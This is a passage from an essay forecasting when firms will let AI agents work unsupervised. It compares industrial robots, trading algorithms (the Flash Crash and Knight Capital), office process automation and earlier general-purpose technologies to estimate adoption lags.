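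Plants elsewhere use similar methods. At a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, The New York Times found robot arms in glass cages to protect the several dozen people still working each shift. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) describes small gas plants whose machines alert an operator miles away when a motor overheats, and shut themselves down if the danger is immediate. The operator tries to restart the process from home before driving over.

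The Journal also followed a maker of plastic gears, ABA-PGT, that had failed at this before. In 1974 its president partitioned off part of his factory and left two machines running, but they couldn't keep making precise enough parts for hours. In the 1990s he bought better machines and built a separate building for them. He wanted to keep people away because they find ways to keep a faulty process going, and he preferred to find a stopped machine in the morning and fix the cause. Deploying agents may require the same discipline, because an employee who corrects an agent's output every day keeps the work moving but hides how often the agent fails.

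Failures are expensive when nobody notices them. One small machine shop lost its profit for the quarter because a die broke overnight during an order for parts in a costly alloy, and the machine had no way to raise an alarm. Removing people completely is also expensive. In the 1980s, IBM's managers planned to assemble printers with nobody present, but they found that getting the last person out "cost a ton of money" and that they gained more by designing products that were easier to assemble.

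A robot cell that runs unattended for 72 hours is repeating a short task, and if it spoils one part, the next starts from a fresh piece of metal. An agent that closes a company's accounts may carry an early mistake through everything that follows. Part of rearranging office work for agents would therefore be splitting long jobs into short ones with a check between them, and completing a job this way would be less of an achievement than its length suggests.

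### What forecasters expected by 1990

Some predictions about robots in the early 1980s were wild, including one that the United States would have 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Hunt and Hunt wrote their book partly to correct these predictions. They estimated that US factories had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, and they collected the forecasts that people in the industry respected. The trade association later counted 37,000 robots, a figure the Los Angeles Times published in September 1991.

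| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 | Multiple of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, president of Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Expert panel run by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
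| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |

All of these forecasts were too high, including Hunt and Hunt's, which was meant to deflate the hype. Commercial interest in selling robots can't fully explain this, since up to 90% of the expert panel came from firms that used robots. The low end of Hunt and Hunt's range came true about four years late. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives an estimate of 53,000 robots at the start of that year. Engelberger thought annual US sales might reach 40,000 in 1990, but even in 2025 US factories installed almost 38,500 robots, the third-highest total on record.

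Hunt and Hunt's own first chapter contained the basis for a better forecast. To show how slowly new production technology spreads, they cited two precedents. The number of computers had grown about 25% a year, and the number of numerically controlled tools 15%. At those rates, 7,000 robots would become 42,000 or 21,000 after eight years, and the actual number fell between the two. Hunt and Hunt instead built their forecast from the details of each industry and each use for robots, and arrived at growth of 30 to 40% a year. This is only one case, and hindsight makes the two precedents look like the natural choice, but it is a very clean example of the outside view beating the inside view on the spread of an automation technology.

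### General Motors buys too many robots

Much of the shortfall came from a single customer. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 14,000 by 1990. It accounted for 40% of the US market, according to Tech Monitor, and when it reconsidered its plan, the industry's sales fell from 6,748 robots in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986.

GM's showcase was its Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with 260 robots and cost $500 million, according to *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas class project based on press reports. Another part of the project, *Results*, says that robots smashed into cars and each other, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so faults went uncorrected. A firm that logs everything its AI agents do could easily have the same problem.

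Toyota's managers took over an old General Motors factory in California as a joint venture and left out most of the new technology. They simplified the job categories, put workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line. The University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* reports that this plant was as productive as General Motors' high-tech ones. General Motors had spent heavily on machines without reorganising the work around them. Other companies have since made the same mistake. The BCG Henderson Institute quotes Elon Musk's admission of "excessive automation" at Tesla and also cites failed factories at Adidas and Stanley Black & Decker.

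The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* attributed the slow adoption of robots partly to older machinery in many American plants, which was less compatible with them. It also cited cheap labour, union resistance and unrealistic hopes for productivity.

### Would agents spread faster?

Agents differ from industrial robots in ways that should speed up deployment. A robot is a capital good that repeats one motion, and engineers have to design a work cell around it. A vendor can copy an agent at almost no cost, and a user can give it a new job in a sentence.

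The cost of installing a robot indicates how much of the delay free robots would have removed. Hunt and Hunt cite estimates for the car industry by William Tanner, a robotics consultant, and William Adolfson. A single machine-loading robot cost $125,000 installed, and less than half of that was for the robot itself. In a $2.5 million welding system with 12 robots, the robots were at most a third of the cost. So if Unimation had given its robots away, buyers would still have had to pay more than half of the bill. Similarly, factory owners who switched to electric motors also had to pay for reorganising the work.

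Costs beyond the robot itself often determined whether a firm bought one. Mansfield found that Japanese firms often bought robots that returned 20% a year, while US firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. A $125,000 installation would have to save $25,000 a year to return 20%, and $37,500 to return 30%. He estimated that Japanese firms would have used at most half as many robots if they had applied the American standard.

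For an agent, the other costs are permissions, data access and process redesign. A firm that wants an agent to pay its suppliers unsupervised might give it an account that can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount. The firm would also put invoices into one format, connect the agent to the ledger and the bank, and decide who gets an alert when an invoice doesn't match an order. The payment limit works like the fence, the standard format like the jig, and the alert like the sensor that stops the line. The firm can change the agent's instructions in a minute, but it may take months to get the bank, the auditors and the security team to agree to the other changes.

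This reply is stronger for permissions than for data access. A vendor can build a connection to a popular accounting package once and sell it to every firm that uses the package, which nobody could do with a jig. Agents can also write much of the connecting software themselves. But however cheap the software becomes, someone at the firm still has to accept responsibility for letting an agent move money.

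Fixtures also narrow what the agent does. A Unimate could in principle do many jobs, but each one in a factory did the job its cell allowed. A firm that sets up an agent to pay invoices likewise learns little about whether the same agent could negotiate with suppliers. Robots are therefore a better precedent for unsupervised work by agents in general than by one agent that can do anything.

### Dates for agents

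If coding agents reached the demonstration stage in 2025 and follow the industrial robots' two-year gap between demonstration and paid, unsupervised service, the first such service would arrive in about 2027, several years earlier than the self-driving precedent suggests. Software is a likely place for it because programmers have spent decades building the equivalent of factory fixtures for their own use, including automated tests, records that let them undo any change, and isolated copies of a system in which mistakes do no harm.

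Mansfield's adoption times then suggest that half of the large firms in an industry would be using unsupervised agents for something between five and 12 years after the first one, or from 2032 to 2039 in the earliest industries. The survey question about half of all suitable day-long tasks needs a different calculation. If the share of tasks grows at a steady annual rate $g$ from $s_0$ to $s_1$, the wait in years is:

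$$t = \frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Suppose agents do 2% of these tasks unsupervised in 2027. If that share grew by 15 to 25% a year, as in Hunt and Hunt's two precedents, it would reach 50% between 2041 and 2050. The 2% is a guess, and each doubling of it would bring the date forward by three to five years. Growth would also slow as the easy tasks ran out, which would push the date back.

The growth rate is the weakest number here because it comes from machines that firms had to build, ship and install. Forecasters can adjust it using what firms pay to prepare an agent for a new task, including staff time and audits, rather than the price of the agent. The robots' rate of 25% is much too low if that cost halves every year, but it is a reasonable default if the cost stays flat while the models get cheaper.

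## The case for earlier software automation

An agent that closes a company's accounts works almost entirely inside computers, so physical surroundings such as roads and factory fences matter little to it. Programs have acted unsupervised on computers for decades. Forecasters who use those programs as the reference class expect firms to let agents work unsupervised soon after the agents become useful, because firms have repeatedly done that with software.

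### Why firms leave software alone early

The argument starts from how much harm mistakes do. If a program files an invoice under the wrong supplier, a clerk can move it the next day, so the job requires less reliability than driving does.

Partial autonomy also saves money in an office, unlike in a taxi that still needs a safety driver. A program that processes invoices can queue the ones it doesn't recognise for a person to handle later. *Get ready for robots* (2016), a guide to automating office work by the consultancy EY, advised firms to start by automating the least valuable 70% of a process and leave the rest to people, since automating the last 30% could double the time a project took.

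EY estimated that a software robot in Europe costs 10 to 20% as much as an office worker. At that rate, automating 70% of cases would cut costs by 56 to 63% if all cases took the same time. EY's own savings figure was lower, at 25 to 40% or more, probably in part because the cases left to people take longer. That is still a good return on a system that can't handle 30% of cases. Firms surveyed by Deloitte, another consultancy, reported recovering their costs in under a year.

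A software company can also send a new version to every customer overnight, which can spread faults as quickly as improvements. Unimation, by contrast, had to build and install each new robot.

### Trading, releases and office robots

In 1987 the trader Thomas Peterffy connected a computer to a Nasdaq terminal to place orders by itself. Nasdaq told him that orders had to come through the keyboard, so his staff built a machine that pressed the keys. Unsupervised use began almost as soon as the system was demonstrated. High-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, dates from the late 1990s or earlier, going by Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*. Industry estimates put its share of US equity volume at roughly 20% in 2005, 60% in 2009 and 50% in the years after. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock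 markets, called high-frequency trading "a dominant component" of the market, as quoted in the course notes *High-Frequency Trading*.

Automated testing and release took longer to become unsupervised. CruiseControl, released in 2001, ran a program's tests whenever someone changed the code. In 2009 an engineer at IMVU, an online chat company, described a system that released new code about 50 times a day without anyone approving each release. After a change passed its tests, the system put it on a small share of the servers and reversed it if errors or load got worse. People still wrote the code, so this is a better precedent for automated checks on an agent's work than for the work itself.

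Robotic process automation (RPA) programs imitate an office worker's clicks and keystrokes, usually to move data between systems that don't connect. Vendors were selling early versions by the mid-2000s. Gartner's *Worldwide Spending on Robotic Process Automation Software to Reach $680 Million* (2018) estimated that 60% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion would have RPA by the end of that year. But only 3% of respondents to Deloitte's 2017 survey had 50 or more robots, as Silicon Republic reported. ITPro's *Almost three-quarters of businesses now use automation technologies* put the share with more than 50 automations at 4% in 2018 and 8% in 2019, and Deloitte found 13% in 2020. The samples differ, but as with numerically controlled machine tools, many more organisations had the technology than used it heavily.

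| | Demonstration | First unsupervised service | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | 1987 | 1987 | About 2009, by share of volume |
| Automated release | 2001 | 2009 at the latest | No clear date, since many firms still have a person approve releases |
| RPA | Early 2000s | By the mid-2000s | About 2018 by share of large firms, after 2020 by amount of use |

These dates are approximate, and for trading and RPA they treat the first working product as the demonstration.

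### How often office automation failed

The most quoted failure rate for RPA comes from EY's 2016 guide, which reported that "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY's later article *Five design principles to help build confidence in RPA* attributes the figure to "an EY study", but the guide describes no survey. The figure was EY's impression from its own work, and clients often called EY in after a first attempt had failed. EY also sold help with such projects. The figure is probably too high for firms in general, though nobody can tell by how much.

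By contrast, Deloitte's *The robots are waiting* reports that more than 90% of surveyed organisations said RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for productivity, compliance and implementation cost. Both figures could be roughly right, because firms that gave up after one bad project would be less likely to answer such questions, and firms that failed at first may have succeeded later.

EY's explanation of the failures is more useful than the percentage it reports. After a day or two of training, most business users could automate a simple process. Learning to build an automation that kept working in daily use took at least two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised practice. Some firms had to rebuild their successful trial versions almost from scratch. In EY's example, three common mistakes extended a job from two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks. So office software also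 has the gap between demo and product that Karpathy saw in self-driving cars, but it lasts only weeks or months.

### What people forecast

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1960 essay that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the passage. By 1985 no machine could replace a secretary, let alone a manager. In 1957 Simon and Allen Newell had forecast extreme changes within about ten years, as *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) recounts.

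Simon was more careful about deployment. He argued that firms would give computers the work at which their advantage over people was greatest, and leave people the rest even if computers were better at everything. Langlois thinks the essay's economic predictions have held up remarkably well. By this reasoning, a firm could decide not to use an agent for a job even if the agent passed every test for it, because the firm has more valuable work for the agent. That is less likely when another copy of the agent costs very little.

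Promises of automatic programming were also too general. IBM's Fortran team expected in 1954 that its new language would nearly eliminate coding and debugging. Fortran did spare programmers most of the work of writing machine instructions, but they went on to write larger programs, which still needed a lot of debugging. In the early 1980s the consultant James Martin was still promoting application development "without programmers".

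Analysts' forecasts for RPA were much narrower and came much closer to the outcome. Horses for Sources' *The Robotic Process Automation market will reach $443 million this year*, Forrester's *Ghost In The Machine?* and Gartner's *Worldwide Robotic Process Automation Software Revenue to Reach Nearly $2 Billion* (2020) all gave figures for 2021. Gartner (2022) put actual RPA software spending that year at $2.39 billion.

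| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Horses for Sources | $1.2 billion for software and services in 2021 | About twice that for software alone |
| Forrester | $2.9 billion by 2021 | $2.39 billion |
| Gartner, 2018 | $2.4 billion in 2022 | Reached a year early |
| Gartner, 2020 | $1.89 billion in 2021 | $2.39 billion |
| Deloitte, 2017 | Near-universal adoption within five years, if growth continued | 73% of organisations used some form of automation in 2020, on a broader definition |

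Most of the spending forecasts were too low, whereas every 1980s forecast for industrial robots was too high. Even an estimate for the current year was too low. In November 2018, Gartner estimated that year's spending at $680 million, but Gartner (2019) later put 2018 revenue at $846 million. But spending measures how many licences firms bought, and the figures for heavy use grew from a very low base. A forecast for agents based on vendors' revenue could therefore predict spending correctly but still misjudge how much work the agents do alone.

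### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' reconstruction of what followed. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the company started a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders first bought the contracts, then began selling them, often to each other. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) describes this feedback loop.

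The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The program went on selling into the recovery until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Some individual shares kept falling for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

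The selling program followed its owner's specification, which left out the price, so testing it for bugs would not have revealed the problem. An agent instructed to pay every overdue invoice by Friday could cause similar trouble if nobody has told it to keep enough cash for wages.

The exchanges cancelled trades whose prices were more than 60% off. In June the SEC (2010) approved a rule that paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In September it extended the rule to more stocks and set clear thresholds for cancelling erroneous trades. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that the SEC later approved bands outside which a stock could not trade, partly because a single erroneous trade could trigger the earlier pauses. Regulators limited how far prices could move before people had time to react, rather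 than trying to make every trading program reliable. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse.

### Knight Capital

The SEC also adopted a rule in November 2010 that made brokers responsible for blocking erroneous orders before they reached the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, broke that rule.

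Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 staff moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

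From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. Staff looked for the fault while the program kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

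Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that neither displayed the limits nor raised an alarm, and at that speed their monitoring was not enough.

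Knight had plenty of warning before its 2012 loss. It had commissioned *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that pointed out the danger of electronic trading with insufficient real-time risk controls. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it fixed little beyond that fault. After the 2012 loss, Knight agreed to have an independent consultant review how it released software, capped its exposure and responded to incidents. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* advised other brokers to consider whether they could halt a system that behaved abnormally.

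The Knight case also weakens the argument for earlier automation based on reversible errors. Going back to the old version made things worse, because that version was safe only if nobody used the switch. Exchanges also cancel trades only when prices are far from the market, so Knight bore the loss on most of its trades. Software errors are easy to reverse when they stay inside the firm's own systems and someone notices them in time.

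### Fixed rules and agents that vary

The main objection to this reference class is that earlier software followed fixed rules. An engineer could read the Power Peg code and work out what it would do, and a test that passed once would pass again under the same conditions. An agent may take different steps when given the same job twice, so one successful run is weaker evidence that the next will succeed. Nobody can predict those steps by reading the billions of numbers inside the agent's model.

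Defenders of the class can reply that firms already rely on software whose individual decisions they can't predict. Many spam filters learn from examples, and many trading programs act on patterns estimated from past prices. Firms limit the harm these programs can do. A spam filter moves a suspicious message to a folder where the recipient can still find it, and a trading firm caps the position a program can build up. The cap works the same way whether the program follows ten rules or runs a neural network. A working $2 million cap probably would have helped Knight, even though being able to inspect its code line by line didn't.

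This is a good reply where a cap can limit the harm, such as a cap on the amount paid, the records changed or the emails sent in an hour. It doesn't help much with an agent that sends one confidential file to the wrong customer, or writes a plausible but mistaken analysis that a manager acts on.

Agents also differ from RPA in how they handle unfamiliar cases. An RPA robot often stops when a screen looks wrong, and a person takes over, whereas an agent may improvise and return something that looks finished. EY's division of labour works only if the firm can tell which 30% of cases need a person. If neither the agent nor an automated test can identify them, someone has to check every case, and most of the saving disappears. This seems a bigger problem for the analogy than variation between runs.

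### What the class predicts for agents

In these histories, the first unsupervised service came between zero and about eight years after the demonstration. If coding agents reached the demonstration stage in 2025, the same gap would put their first unsupervised service between 2025 and about 2033. As with the robot precedent, the early end is more likely for software with good tests. Reconciling records and sorting customer requests should also come early, if the agent can hand off uncertain cases. Negotiating contracts and sending sensitive data outside the firm should come later.

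Wide use took much longer. High-frequency trading came to account for most US equity volume about 11 years after the late 1990s, or 22 years after Peterffy's machine. Counting from a first unsupervised agent service in 2026, the same gaps suggest that agents will be doing half of the day-long tasks that suit them by some point between 2037 and 2048. RPA took about 15 years to reach most large firms and was still doing little of their work, which favours the later part of the range.

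The class is also biased towards success, because it consists of programs that firms kept using. Each did a narrow job that its owner had specified. Simon and the Fortran team expected computers to take over whole kinds of work, and they were wrong by decades. Today's agents can do far more than any program those forecasters had, but firms still have to prepare for each kind of task separately, as they did with robots. The class is therefore more useful for forecasting a separate deployment date for each task than a single date for general-purpose agents.

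## The case for earlier general-purpose technologies

AI agents that can do many kinds of work may have more in common with steam, electricity and computing than with a trading program or an invoice robot, which takes over one job and leaves the rest of the firm much as it was. Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because they spread to most industries and prompt further inventions in them. These technologies took decades to change how firms work, so forecasters who use them as the reference class expect agents to take decades too, however quickly the models improve.

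### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category. They mean that AI will go through the same slow stages as those technologies did. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* gives examples of each stage and what limits its speed:

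| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Better language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | Coding agents | Products have to work reliably, which takes more than a capable model |
| Adoption | Programmers learn which jobs to give an agent | Learning takes time, and mistakes can do harm |
| Diffusion | Perhaps software made for each team instead of for millions of buyers | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

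A company can release a better model to everyone in a day, but the later stages depend on people. Staff have to learn which tasks to hand over and which mistakes to watch for. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, where an agent can't read it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) argued that the last stage takes decades. He thought it had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted agents early.

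Better models alone may not shorten that stage. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result, with AI speeding up the middle layer. In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If agents did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast. Delivery includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it, which amounts to supervising the agent that wrote it.

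Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim about uses in which errors do serious harm, based on different evidence. They listed about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A complex model is hard to test for every condition in which it will be used. For example, the medical-records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

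For safety-critical uses, they predict that organisations will keep modern AI out of decisions for a long time, often because regulators require it. For ordinary uses, they accept that people start using AI quickly but expect the benefits to stay small until firms reorganise. One of these predictions could be wrong even if the other is right.

### Redesigning the factory

Proponents' main precedent is electrification, as described by the Stanford economic historian Paul David. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to the History News Network. Figures cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* show that 3% of homes had electric lighting at that time and that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical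 power in factories.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The building had several floors arranged around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work. They also had to train and hire people differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy.

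By David's account, electricity supplied slightly more than half of factory power in the early 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's first central station opened in 1882. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War. Factories built around electric motors needed less fixed capital, and each worker produced more.

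Part of the delay in factory electrification came from the value of existing plants and had little to do with learning. A steam-powered mill in good order was worth keeping, so the new layout spread first in industries that were building new plants anyway. Old databases, long contracts and managers who want to keep their departments may slow the adoption of AI agents in offices in a similar way.

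Steam and computers were about as slow:

| Technology | Starting point | Wide use or measurable effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | Largest contribution to British productivity growth, after 1850 | 80 years or more |
| Electric motors | Edison's central station, 1882 | Just over half of US factory power, early 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial machines, 1951 | Faster US productivity growth, from about 1995 | About 45 years |

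The steam estimate comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. The starting points are debatable, and counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 would cut the gap for computers to 24 years. The class is also small, and it is biased towards success because nobody calls a technology general-purpose until it has spread.

### Why the gains show up late

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain part of the delay with their "productivity J-curve". A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. National statistics record the cost of that work but mostly don't count the result as an asset, so measured productivity dips before it rises, like the letter J.

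Suppose ten accountants close 100 sets of accounts a month. Two of them spend a year reorganising the work for agents, so the firm closes only 80 sets a month and its measured productivity falls by 20%. The next year all ten are closing accounts again, and they finish 150 sets a month. Measured productivity rises by 88%, although part of that gain is the return on the previous year's uncounted work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting such investments in computing would put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

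Weak productivity figures in the first years of agent deployment would be hard to interpret, because firms investing heavily in agents could look the same as firms wasting money on them.

### Adoption lags across countries

Economists have also measured how long technologies took to spread from country to country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) studied 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

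They infer the date when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its growth curve. Their method follows Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), and a simple version of the curve is:

$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention, and $D$ is the adoption lag. $\beta_1$ captures how intensively the country uses the technology, $\beta_2$ is steady growth, and $\beta_3$ sets the strength of the early surge. Use grows fastest just after arrival because the last term has a slope of $\beta_3/(t-\tau-D)$. If a technology was invented in 1900, $\beta_3$ is 1, and the last term adds 10% a year in 1950, then $50 - D = 10$, so the lag is 40 years and the technology arrived in 1940.

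Fink and colleagues found that the average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito likewise found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones. The fall in the lag is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the data can't yet include the longest lags for recent technologies. If a technology from 2005 takes 40 years to reach some country, it won't appear in that country's data until 2045.

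The 15-year lag is an average that includes many poor countries, and it ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it. Adding it to 2025 therefore doesn't show when American firms will be using agents widely. By this measure, the lag for chatbots is close to zero in much of the world. Intensity of use is measured separately, and in developing economies it averages only 53% of the level in advanced ones. Comin and colleagues also found that the amount of use doesn't follow the S-shaped curve that forecasters usually fit to the share of adopters.

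### What people forecast

In June 1975 BusinessWeek asked experts about the office of the future. George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, correctly predicted that within 20 years he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and call up documents on it. Vincent Giuliano, of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, expected businesses to be using less paper for records and letters by 1980 and to handle most records electronically by 1990. But office paper use kept rising through the 1990s, as people changed their habits much more slowly than they adopted the equipment.

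Forecasts about AI have gone wrong in a similar way. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan pointed out in his keynote that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, he and Kapoor called the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo conceded that his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong.

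The history of earlier general-purpose technologies has produced one good forecast. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Two years later David used the history of the dynamo, the electric generator, to argue that the gains were delayed. US productivity growth did pick up from about 1995, though it slowed again about ten years later. David stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on chance and on earlier choices, which is a good reason not to use any of them to forecast a precise date.

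### A billion users

The spread of chatbots looks like strong evidence against a wait of decades. Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion total weekly users for September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, while Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) calls the same spread boring.

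Narayanan and Kapoor reply that one should count hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. In their essay, they put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to saving a quarter of the time in those hours. They add in their guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users tried them on a given day.

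Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have since repeated their 2024 survey. In August 2025 about 55% of adults used generative AI, and the share of work hours spent using it had reached 5.7%, up from 4.1% the previous November. That share is still low, but it grew by about 55% a year, compared with 15 to 25% for the computers and machine tools that Hunt and Hunt cited. Nine months is too short for a reliable trend, but this growth weakens the claim that only the headline numbers are growing fast.

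Another of the guide's arguments now looks weak. The guide noted that ChatGPT had taken about a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, suggesting that it had run out of curious early adopters. By the month after the guide appeared, the number of users had quadrupled.

Surveys of professionals are hard to compare because the results depend so much on the question asked. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In both cases a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do, so neither figure shows that anyone trusts AI to work alone.

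Counting hours of use also doesn't work for unsupervised agents. If an agent reconciles accounts overnight, nobody spends work hours using it, so a survey of workers would miss it. A better measure is the number of hours a skilled person would have needed to do the work the agent completes.

### If AI does the adapting

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, an AI agent might be able to reorganise an office. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of both sides, Steve Newman suggests that AI might adapt to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure them. The AI Futures Project argues that this is already happening, because AI is enough like a person to fit into existing work. A lawyer, for example, can consult it much as she would a paralegal. The group also expects the boldest users to set the pace, especially AI companies, which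 face little regulation and could use AI to speed up their own research.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, every layer of the sandwich is open to automation. A forum post with nearly the same title, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that search, social media and smartphones are closer precedents for AI than the personal computer, and that they took off in years rather than decades. Its author still grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion.

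Narayanan answered in his keynote that factory owners had also hoped for a drop-in replacement, and it didn't work. Firms still have to deal with unreliable agents, old systems, unwritten knowledge and regulation, and he doesn't think the next model release will fix those problems, even if AI systems start to build their own successors. A new medical treatment, for instance, often needs 10 to 15 years of trials, however quickly someone designs it. The guide concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still held in November that human and organisational change limits the pace more than capability does.

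As with the robots' fixtures, this answer is most convincing where a firm needs someone else's consent. It is weaker inside the firm, because much of the work of reorganising an office is office work, such as tracing how invoices move between departments and drafting new procedures, and agents can already do some of that. A new firm can also build itself around agents from the start, just as new plants were the first to do without belts, and it doesn't have to wait for a building. These differences probably make 40 years too long for agents, though nobody has a good estimate of how much too long.

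### First trusted use and economy-wide effect

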